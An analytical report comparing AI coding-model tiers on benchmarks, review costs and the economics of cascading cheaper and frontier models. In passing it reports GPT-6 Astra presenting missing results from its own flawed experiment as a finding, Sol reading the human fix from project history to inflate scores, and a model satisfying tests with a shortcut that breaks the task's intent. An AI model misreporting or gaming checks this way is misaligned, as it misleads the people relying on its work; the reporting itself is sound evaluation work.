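One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings, some of them several lines long, through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will be written there. The task's author made this a blocker.

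Lu and colleagues published the first scores in June 2026. Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model they tested, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8% on the same three sets. On the hardest 50, strong models from two other companies, GPT-5.5 (6.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.7%), scored closer to Kimi than to Opus.

The three sets are nested, so subtracting one set's results from another's gives a rough score for each third of the tasks. The calculation assumes that every task counts equally and that each model did best at the same reasoning effort on all three sets.

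| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% | 8 |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% | 27 |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 10 |

On the easiest third of tasks, the open model, Kimi, came close to Opus even though the grading also covered style, scope and useful tests. On the middle third, it scored about half as high as Opus. The gap narrowed again on the hardest tasks because Opus also failed most of them. The stronger model therefore helps most on tasks of medium difficulty, as in the SWE-bench runs of GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each published score combines correctness with quality, so the scores don't show whether Kimi's working code is worse or its code just fails more often.

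Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and reports a FrontierCode score for Devin Fusion, a product that splits a task between two models. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Cognition says FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-bench Pro, but this is its own measurement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, models in the updated version run in several harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin. That version also gives zero to any run in which the agent used the internet unfairly, such as by consulting a page that contains the solution.

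Among newer models, FrontierCode, which requires code that is fit to merge, shows little difference between the standard and frontier tiers. *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from Mercor, which works with Cognition on FrontierCode, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% with medium effort and Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% with extra-high effort. Fable 5 is the older model, so here a newer model from a cheaper line has caught up with an older one from the top line. The near-tie that OpenAI reported between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra was also on FrontierCode, in its second version.

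### Whole assignments

Much engineering work ends in a report, a drawing or a decision, which tests do little to help judge. Mercor also runs a benchmark of 85 mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering assignments, with full project folders and the relevant building and safety codes. The standard is work that a licensed reviewer would sign off on. Opus 5.5 scored 48.3%, GPT-6 Astra 45.8% and Sonnet 5.5 43.5%. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and scored nine-tenths as high. It also beat the older Opus 5, which scored 40.0%. All four models scored below 50%, so an engineer would have to check the work of any of them.

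In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it applies to its own staff, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

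In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The code had run and produced numbers, but recognizing that they were meaningless required a reader who understood the experiment.

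In the October results, closed frontier models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended ones such as designing an informative experiment. Open-weight models did poorly even on the well-defined tasks. These results are less encouraging for cheaper models than those from the easiest third of FrontierCode, perhaps because Epoch's tasks required models to gather their own background material and use several tools.

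Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

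This gap lies within one tier, so a buyer could not have told from the price or the benchmark index which model did Epoch's work better. The October pair had shown the opposite pattern, with different index scores but a tie on Epoch's own tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index and three points behind on the index's software version. Grading a sample of its own work is probably the safest way for a team to find out which model suits it, and some companies have built private benchmarks for this purpose.

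The 17-point figure needs some caution. October's round had 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so a few good or bad attempts could change an average a lot. Epoch also applies its own standards, and another employer might care less about a cluttered chart. The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for models.

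Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Any cascade in which a model judges whether its own answer is good enough may therefore accept work that a person would reject.

The widest difference between neighbouring tiers comes from freelance work. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, computer-aided design, video and web apps. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare each result with the version a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the projects at $144,000 in total. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, or about 38, 20 and 15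 projects.

Fable 5 therefore completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, the model from the next line down. Its lead was much wider than on SWE-bench Pro, but that does not by itself show that human graders see a difference that tests miss. The difficulty of the work seems to explain much of the change, because Fable's lead was also wide on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which is scored automatically. When the work is so hard that both models usually fail, a modest lead in percentage points is a large ratio. Separating the effect of the grader from the effect of the task requires grading the same work both ways, as METR did.

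### What review costs a firm

The model provider's bill doesn't include the time people spend on this checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how coding and review changed at 718 firms after they adopted AI tools. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes, project tickets and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026.

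Chen and Stratton estimated the tools' effect by using differences in when firms adopted them. They compared the change at firms that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted one. The method works if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing often depended on legal checks, security approval and pilot schemes, which take longer at some firms than at others.

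Coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat, had small effects, while coding agents had larger ones. After firms adopted agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are code changes sent for review. But completed project tickets rose only slightly. That increase could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out one of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used a model that predicts how long each ticket should take, and found no sign that tickets had become larger.

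They trace the shortfall to review. After engineers began using agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Part of the time engineers saved on writing code therefore went into reviewing it and requesting revisions.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper that follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, also finds that much of the extra code written with AI tools doesn't turn into extra finished work. Three generations of AI coding tools together raised the number of commits, the small saved steps in which developers record their work, by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%. The paper studies developers instead of firms and uses different measures, so its percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

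Chen and Stratton's study groups firms by when they adopted assistants or agents, not by which models their engineers chose, so it shows that reviewing agents' code takes work but not whether cheaper models add to that work. They plausibly could, if their changes need more corrections. They might make no difference on simple jobs, where the FrontierCode scores suggest that an open model's changes are nearly as good as a frontier model's. A firm could find out by recording which model wrote each change, how long the review took and how many rounds of revision followed.

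## What each tier costs per finished task

The cost of a code change includes reviewers' time and the provider's bill. Price per token is a poor guide to that bill because the cost per solved task also depends on how many tokens a model uses per attempt and how often it succeeds. A model at a quarter of the price that uses twice as many tokens per attempt and solves half as many tasks costs the same per solved task as the more expensive model. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats cost per successful task as the final measure of efficiency.

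### How many tokens a coding task takes

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each model four times per task in the OpenHands harness. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about a coding problem and 3,500 times as many as answering a coding question in one reply.

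The same model can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another, but the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found a similar spread in 2,700 runs of a newer model, Kimi K3, on five of the same tasks.

Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on.

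Some models also use far more tokens than others for the same work. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the heavy users weren't just attempting harder problems. GPT-5 used under half a million more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. A model that keeps going when it is stuck has a higher cost per solve. The token counts are a safer guide than the dollar costs Bai and colleagues give, because their formula for GPT-5 charges cached input at a fifth of the input price, although the cached price they quote is a tenth.

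The cost of a task is hard to predict. About 11% of the tasks that would take an engineer over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task that would take under 15 minutes. Bai and colleagues also had each model inspect the code and estimate its own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to underestimate. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

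A trial run of a task predicts its cost better than data from earlier tasks does. In Smékal's experiment, a single 11-cent run predicted what the same task would cost with other instructions and effort settings, with a typical error of 36%. Predictions from earlier tasks alone were off by 161%. But Kimi K3 nearly always solved four of the five tasks, so the trial run would often have finished the job.

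### What a session costs, turn by turn

Nearly all the tokens in a coding session are input, because every turn resends the conversation. In the 20-turn session described earlier, the first request holds 10,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000. If 500 of the tokens added each turn are the model's reply, GPT-6.2 Astra reads 580,000 tokens over the session and writes 10,000. Without caching, the input costs $4.64 and the output costs $0.40.

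With caching, Astra processes each piece of text in full only once. The last request contains all the new text in the session, 48,000 tokens, and storing it for 30 minutes at OpenAI's price of $10 per million tokens costs 48 cents. The other 532,000 input tokens are repeats, which cost 21 cents at the cached price. Including output, the session costs $1.09, about a fifth of the uncached price. The same session on GPT-6.2 Sol costs 27 cents.

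Now suppose the team starts with Sol and switches to Astra after ten turns. The first request after the switch holds 30,000 tokens. Sol's cache holds 28,000 of them, but Astra can't use it.

| Session of 20 turns | New text | Cached text | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra throughout | $0.48 | $0.21 | $0.40 | $1.09 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol throughout | $0.12 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.27 |
| Sol for 10 turns, then Astra | $0.55 | $0.15 | $0.25 | $0.95 |
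| Astra for 10 turns, then Sol | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.75 |

In the third row, Sol does half the turns, but the team saves only 13% compared with using Astra throughout. Astra has to read Sol's half of the conversation from scratch, which adds 27 cents, about as much as the whole session would have cost on Sol. Switching from Astra to Sol instead saves 31%, because Sol does the rereading at a quarter of Astra's price. A late switch costs more than an early one because there is more conversation to reread. The example assumes that both models need the same number of turns and that the cache doesn't expire during a pause.

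A team can incur this cost without noticing. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code has a setting that uses Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan, and each switch between them starts a fresh cache. On most Claude models, changing the effort level mid-session also starts a fresh cache.

*Prompt Caching*, by the routing software maker LiteLLM, disputes the idea that routing wastes the cache. It reports that on 95 real agent sessions, a router with caching cost 37.4% less than one fixed model with caching. It mainly argues that when a session returns to an earlier model, that model's cache is still there. This is true until the cache expires, although the returning model still has to read whatever the other one added. The result is consistent with the example, in which both mixed sessions cost less than Astra alone. The saving depends on which fixed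 model the router is compared with, and the 37.4% figure covers only cost.

The price list determines whether input still makes up most of the bill after caching. In Bai and colleagues' runs with Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest cost at every stage of the work. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites data from Vantage, a company that tracks cloud spending, in which input accounts for about 85% of a typical session's cost. With Kimi K3, however, Smékal found that output was 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost. With GPT-6.2 Astra, output is similarly under 2% of the tokens in the example but 37% of the bill. For models with such large cache discounts, a team saves more by reducing the number of turns or the amount of thinking than by trimming the conversation.

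Trimming context can raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased costs by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, on data-analysis tasks. Compaction raised GPT-5.5's cost from $0.34 to $2.67 a task, because the model kept rechecking its work.

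### When the model with the lower price costs more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running eight models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and coding. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models, or 22%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but answering all the questions cost $643 with Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6's list price was about twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the questions cost $768 with Opus and $1,169 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

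The main cause of the reversals was thinking tokens, which providers bill as output. On one lottery problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, so Flash's answer cost 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without thinking tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of the money spent on generated tokens for single questions.

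The largest reversal that Chen and colleagues report, 28-fold, is less informative than it looks. It compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which apparently ran without extended thinking. They also compared the cost of answering the questions rather than the cost per right answer, so a cheap model that was often wrong would look more economical than it was.

These were all single questions. A May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* adds agent tasks and puts the share of reversals at 32%. It also changed some of the models, so the agent tasks may not account for the whole increase.

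Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example from agent work in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. Most of them work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models. On competition mathematics, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $3 in total and GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, cost $72. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek cost $510 and Sol cost $165, or roughly $2.25 and 48 cents per solved task. However, DeepSeek's agent had nine times the usual time limit, which gave it more time to run up costs. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek cost less than a tenth as much as Sol.

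Cheaper models often stay cheaper once the cost of failures is included. *Switchcraft*, a study of routing for single tool requests, found that the measured costs of eight models fell in the same order as their list prices, except that the two cheapest swapped places. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compared four coding-agent setups on 300 tasks. The cheapest solved 66% of them at 16 cents per solved task, and the most accurate solved 77% at 68 cents.

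Those averages don't show the cost of each additional solved task. Over the 300 tasks, the most accurate setup solved 33 more than the cheapest and cost about $125 more, or about $3.80 per additional task solved. Whether that is worth paying depends on the cost of having a person do the same work.

Retrying with the same model can also solve those extra tasks, but each gain takes more tokens than the last. *FC-SWE* (2026) let a model retry software tasks until it succeeded or reached a limit. The model needed up to five attempts and 8.2 million tokens per task to solve half of the tasks, and up to ten attempts and 13.6 million tokens per task to solve 60%. The last ten percentage points took about two-thirds as many tokens as the first fifty. A stronger model that solved 60% on its first attempt could cost several times as much per token and still be cheaper overall. These token counts assume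 that a reliable check stops the retries after a success.

### Lower effort or a cheaper model

A team can spend less by lowering the frontier model's reasoning effort instead of changing tier. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost 27 cents a task at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high on SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved at every setting, partly because the average number of turns rose from 15 to 28. In Smékal's runs, Kimi K3 cost 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum. Effort changed the cost four- to fivefold in both cases. That is about as much as moving between the standard and frontier tiers at December 2026 prices, but much less than the 80-fold difference between the frontier and light tiers.

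Sun and colleagues' results let us compare tiers directly. The prices below are from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Each average cost is the model's total Terminal-Bench bill divided by its number of runs across all five effort settings.

| Model and effort | Output price per million tokens | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro (44 tasks) | Average cost of a Terminal-Bench run, all settings |
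|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | $20.00 | 76.4% | 59.1% | 37 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | $20.00 | 82.0% | 59.1% | 37 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra-high | $12.00 | 74.2% | 61.4% | 30 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra-high | $1.20 | 70.8% | 56.8% | 4 cents |

Sol at low effort did about as well as Terra at extra-high, solving two more of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and one fewer of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Low effort normally costs less than a model's average and extra-high costs more, so Sol was probably no more expensive than Terra here. Luna's extra-high runs on Terminal-Bench cost at most 22 cents a task, even if they made up its entire bill for that benchmark. Luna solved 63 tasks at that setting, compared with 68 for Sol at low effort. So running the frontier model at low effort competes well with using a model at half its price, but much less well with using one at a twentieth.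 Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

The SWE-bench Pro column uses a corrected version of the benchmark, because the original overstated how much higher effort helps. The original included the human fix in the project history. Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Some published gains from higher effort may therefore come from finding the answer instead of working it out.

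Turning reasoning off can cost more than setting it to low. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 turns with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Similarly, in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, moving one model from low to medium effort raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average time per task from 492 to 268 seconds.

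Since neither extreme is safe, Sun and colleagues tried starting each task at the lowest reasoning setting and repeating it at the highest if it failed the benchmark's check. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate was 88.6% with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest setting, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. For four of the eight models, both success and cost rose, and a team without a reliable check couldn't use the method.

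A user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and estimated that including it raises the cost of an extra-high run of Sol from $1.24 to $4.62. This assumes the user does nothing else while waiting. An engineer who works on another task while the agent runs loses much less.

The newest models differ just as widely. On office tasks in *CoworkerBench* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed 55.1% of runs using an average of six reasoning tokens per run, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort passed 55.3% using an average of 41,299. The cost per passing run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

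Higher effort settings are more likely to be worth their cost on harder tasks. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, *cua-speedrun* found that GPT-6 Astra at medium effort came within two points of its extra-high score at 15% less cost. On the harder OSWorld2, high effort scored 7.8 points above medium. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had an easier task, building the core of a business-management program. It got full marks at every effort setting, and the cost was $1.00 at low effort and $2.71 at high.

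## When trying the cheaper model first saves money

Whether a cascade costs less than using the frontier model throughout depends mainly on how often the cheaper model succeeds. A short calculation gives the success rate needed to save money, but it gets more complicated when some failures go unnoticed.

### The break-even rule

Let c_L be the average cost of a task on the cheaper model, c_H the average cost on the frontier model, and p the share of tasks that the cheaper model solves. Suppose that the verification gate catches every failure and accepts every success. The team then pays c_L on every task and c_H on the failures, so trying the cheaper model first costs on average

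c_L + (1 − p) · c_H

per task. Using only the frontier model costs c_H. The first figure is lower whenever

p > c_L / c_H.

If the cheaper model costs a fifth as much as the frontier model, trying it first saves money only when it solves more than 20% of the tasks. The saving, as a share of the bill for using only the frontier model, is the share of tasks the cheaper model solves minus the cost ratio. If it solves half the tasks, the team saves 30%.

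*TRIAGE* (Madeyski, 2026) derives this rule for coding agents and, at April 2026 prices, puts the threshold at about 20% for trying Anthropic's Haiku before Opus. That figure is a ratio of list prices, but the rule uses the cost of a whole task, which also depends on how many tokens each model uses. In the Terminal-Bench runs by Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so trying it first could not have saved money at any success rate. If two models use the same number of tokens, December 2026 list prices give a threshold of 25% for trying Sonnet 5.5 before Fable 5.2, and just over 1% for trying Haiku 5.5 before Fable 5.2 on short requests.

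Madeyski's main proposal is to use code quality to decide which tasks the cheaper model should try. A router would look up quality scores for the files that a task mentions, send tasks on clean code to a light model, and rerun any failures on the strongest one. This would save money only if (1) the light model's pass rate on the tasks it receives exceeds its cost as a fraction of the strongest model's, and (2) code quality predicts which tasks need a stronger model at least slightly better than chance. The paper reports no runs, but Madeyski plans to test both conditions on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, running each task three times on each of three model tiers, for 2,700 runs in all.

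There is little evidence for the proposal. It relies on the refactoring experiment by Borg and colleagues, which Madeyski interprets as showing that messy code hurts mid-sized models but not frontier ones. The experiment included too few Claude runs to establish that frontier models are unaffected. Madeyski also acknowledges that a bug report often doesn't name the files to change, so the router would have to guess which files' quality scores to look up.

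Two other papers state the same break-even condition. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which the stronger model costs 2.7 times as much and the cheaper one's answers are acceptable 80% of the time. Trying the cheaper model first then saves 43%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* adds that the rule holds only for two models. Suppose three models cost $1, $2 and $100 a task. The first can save money even if it handles only 10% of tasks, below the 50% that the rule requires against the second. If the gate wrongly rejects the second model's answers on those same tasks, removing the first model would send them all to the $100 model and raise the average cost from $12.80 to $22. A team with three tiers therefore has to compare the total cost with and without each model.

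### A worked example

*Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models from early 2026 on all 266 Python tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, solved 149 of them (56.0%) at an average of $0.106 a task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 158 (59.4%) at $0.757. Kimi cost 14% as much as Opus, so its success rate was four times the threshold for saving money. Trying Kimi first and using Opus only when it fails would cost $0.106 plus 44% of $0.757, or about $0.44 a task, 42% less than using Opus for everything.

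The rule gives a similar result for an older pair with a wider gap in ability. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of SWE-bench Verified at 3.3 cents a task, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% at 78 cents a task. The threshold for this pair is only 4%, and trying GPT-5 mini first would save 51%.

Both savings estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the frontier model costs no more to run on an escalated task than on an average one. The frontier model would receive only the tasks that the cheaper model failed, which are harder on average. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, and its failed runs were between 14% and 112% longer than its successful ones. Task difficulty seems to explain why the failed runs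 were longer, because when the paper compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were slightly longer than the failed ones, at 44 steps against 40.

If the tasks that Kimi fails cost Opus 50% more than its average task, the saving falls from 42% to 20%. If they cost 96% more, the saving disappears. NS and colleagues stopped each run at 50 model calls or about $2, which capped the cost of hard tasks. A team without such limits might find a larger cost difference. It could check by running the frontier model on a sample of the cheaper model's failures and using that cost in place of the overall average.

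*Smart Model Routing* gives an extreme example in which a router sends 2% of requests to a model with 25 times the price. Compared with sending every request to the expensive model, this would cut the bill by a factor of 17 if all requests used the same number of tokens, but by a factor of only 1.5 if that 2% used 100 times as many tokens as the others.

### Errors that the gate misses

The break-even rule also wrongly counts every patch the gate accepts as a success. A gate that accepted everything would produce the lowest bill, since the team would never pay for the frontier model. The calculation therefore has to include the cost of bad patches.

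This takes four more quantities. Let q be the frontier model's success rate and d the share of the cheaper model's failures that the gate detects. Let h be the chance that the frontier model repairs a detected failure, and L the loss in dollars from each bad patch. Trying the cheaper model first then costs

c_L + (1 − p) · d · c_H + (1 − p) · (1 − d·h) · L

per task, and using only the frontier model costs

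c_H + (1 − q) · L.

In the first formula, the middle term is the cost of escalating detected failures. The last term is the loss from patches that are still bad at the end, either because the gate missed them or the frontier model couldn't repair them.

Using the frontier model's overall success rate, q, for h would be a mistake. Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy and half are hard. Both models solve all the easy ones, but the cheaper model solves none of the hard ones and the frontier model solves a fifth of them, so q is 60%. If the team tries the cheaper model first, the frontier model receives only hard tasks, so h is 20%. The two models together then solve 60% of the tasks, no more than the frontier model alone. Using q for h would put that figure at 80%.

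For Kimi and Opus, h is an assumption. If Opus can solve everything that Kimi solves, it repairs only nine of Kimi's 117 failures, and h is 0.08, the lowest value consistent with the scores. NS and colleagues also compared the published results of other models on SWE-bench Pro and found that, on average, a stronger model also solved about 77% of the tasks a weaker one solved. The same overlap between Kimi and Opus would make h about 0.37.

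The value of d depends on the tests, and an agent's own tests make a poor gate. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build features in stages. The agents finished 74% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50% of all stages. These figures imply that requiring the agent's own tests to pass would have caught about 30% of the failures and rejected about 23% of the good work.

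A project's own tests are more useful but still miss many faulty patches. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model. When the model had run the test file or module that contains the hidden tests and it had passed, 28% of the patches still failed the hidden tests.

Full benchmark tests also pass some bad patches. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote extra tests to distinguish each accepted patch from the human fix, and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites another project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of accepted patches. If a fifth of Kimi's accepted patches were wrong, the benchmark's tests would be catching about 80% of Kimi's failures, and a team's own tests would probably catch fewer.

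The table below uses d = 0.5, meaning that the gate catches half of the failures. It compares a loss of $1 per bad patch, which might suit a throwaway script, with a loss of $100, roughly the cost of an hour or two of an engineer's time. L, d and h are all assumptions. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, h is 0.41, which follows from the 94% overlap that NS and colleagues found between models on SWE-bench Verified.

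| Models | Assumed h | Assumed L | Cheaper model alone | Cheaper model first | Frontier model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.08 | $1 | $0.55 | $0.69 | $1.16 |
| Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | $1 | $0.55 | $0.63 | $1.16 |
| GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | $1 | $0.48 | $0.56 | $1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.08 | $100 | $44.09 | $42.50 | $41.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | $100 | $44.09 | $36.12 | $41.36 |
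| GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | $100 | $44.43 | $35.50 | $30.38 |

When a bad patch costs only $1, using the cheaper model without escalating its failures is the best choice for both pairs. Escalating a failure costs c_H and avoids an average loss of h·L, so it is worthwhile only if h·L is greater than c_H. For Kimi and Opus, L must be more than about $2 if h is 0.37, or about $9.50 if h is 0.08. The cost of the cheap attempt doesn't affect this decision because that money is already spent.

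At $100, the model bill hardly matters, and the best arrangement is the one that leaves the fewest bad patches. Kimi first beats Opus alone if h is 0.37, because Opus then repairs many of Kimi's failures. If h is 0.08, Opus alone is cheaper for any loss above about $30. Gemini alone is cheaper than GPT-5 mini first for any loss above about $10. In general, when the loss is large, trying the cheaper model first is better only if

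d · h > (q − p) / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is 0.08 for Kimi and Opus, which have similar success rates, and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini. With h at 0.41, the gate would have to catch at least 81% of GPT-5 mini's failures. Improving the tests could therefore help this pair as much as using a better cheap model.

The formula simplifies in several ways. It assigns the same loss to every bad patch, although a failure that an engineer knows about usually costs less than one that reaches customers. It ignores the unnecessary escalations that occur when the gate rejects good work. It also treats benchmark scores as true success rates, although weak tests inflate those scores and overly strict tests lower them. Aggarwal and Hu judged that 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that require details the task never specifies. Finally, the formula leaves out alternatives to escalation.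 He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeRescue* that the cheaper model can also revise its work using the error message or start again with a new plan.

Earlier work on the cost of mistakes was less favourable to cascades. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) defined a "price of error" that corresponds to L. They tested the models of that time on non-coding tasks and found that one large model usually beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. Their cascades used the small model's confidence in its answer, instead of a test suite, to decide when to escalate. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model at error prices up to $10,000. Llama did relatively badly on its own, so its cascade must have succeeded because it gave a better signal of when to escalate.

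*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) also concludes that escalation is rarely the best policy. It uses a mathematical model in which a provider loses money whenever a user gives up on a task. But the model assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, so a failure is no evidence of how hard the task is. Coding agents fail more often on hard tasks, so the result is a weak guide to their use.

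### Splitting tasks at random

Any arrangement of two models should also beat the blind-mixing line, which shows the results a team would get by assigning tasks to the two models at random. With Kimi and Opus, a team that randomly sent about 5% of tasks to Opus and the rest to Kimi would spend an average of $0.137 a task and solve about 56.2% of them.

A router that costs $0.137 a task and solves 56.2% of tasks therefore adds nothing, even though it costs 82% less than Opus and its success rate is only three percentage points lower. Kimi's low price accounts for the whole saving. A router is worth having only if it solves more than 56.2% at that cost. The system that NS and colleagues built solved 59.8%.

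Moving all the work from Kimi to Opus solves only nine more of the 266 tasks and adds $173 to the bill, or about $19 per additional task. Even that nine-task difference could be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 newer bugs, NS and colleagues found that Kimi solved 52 and Opus 48, so paying for Opus would not have increased the number solved.

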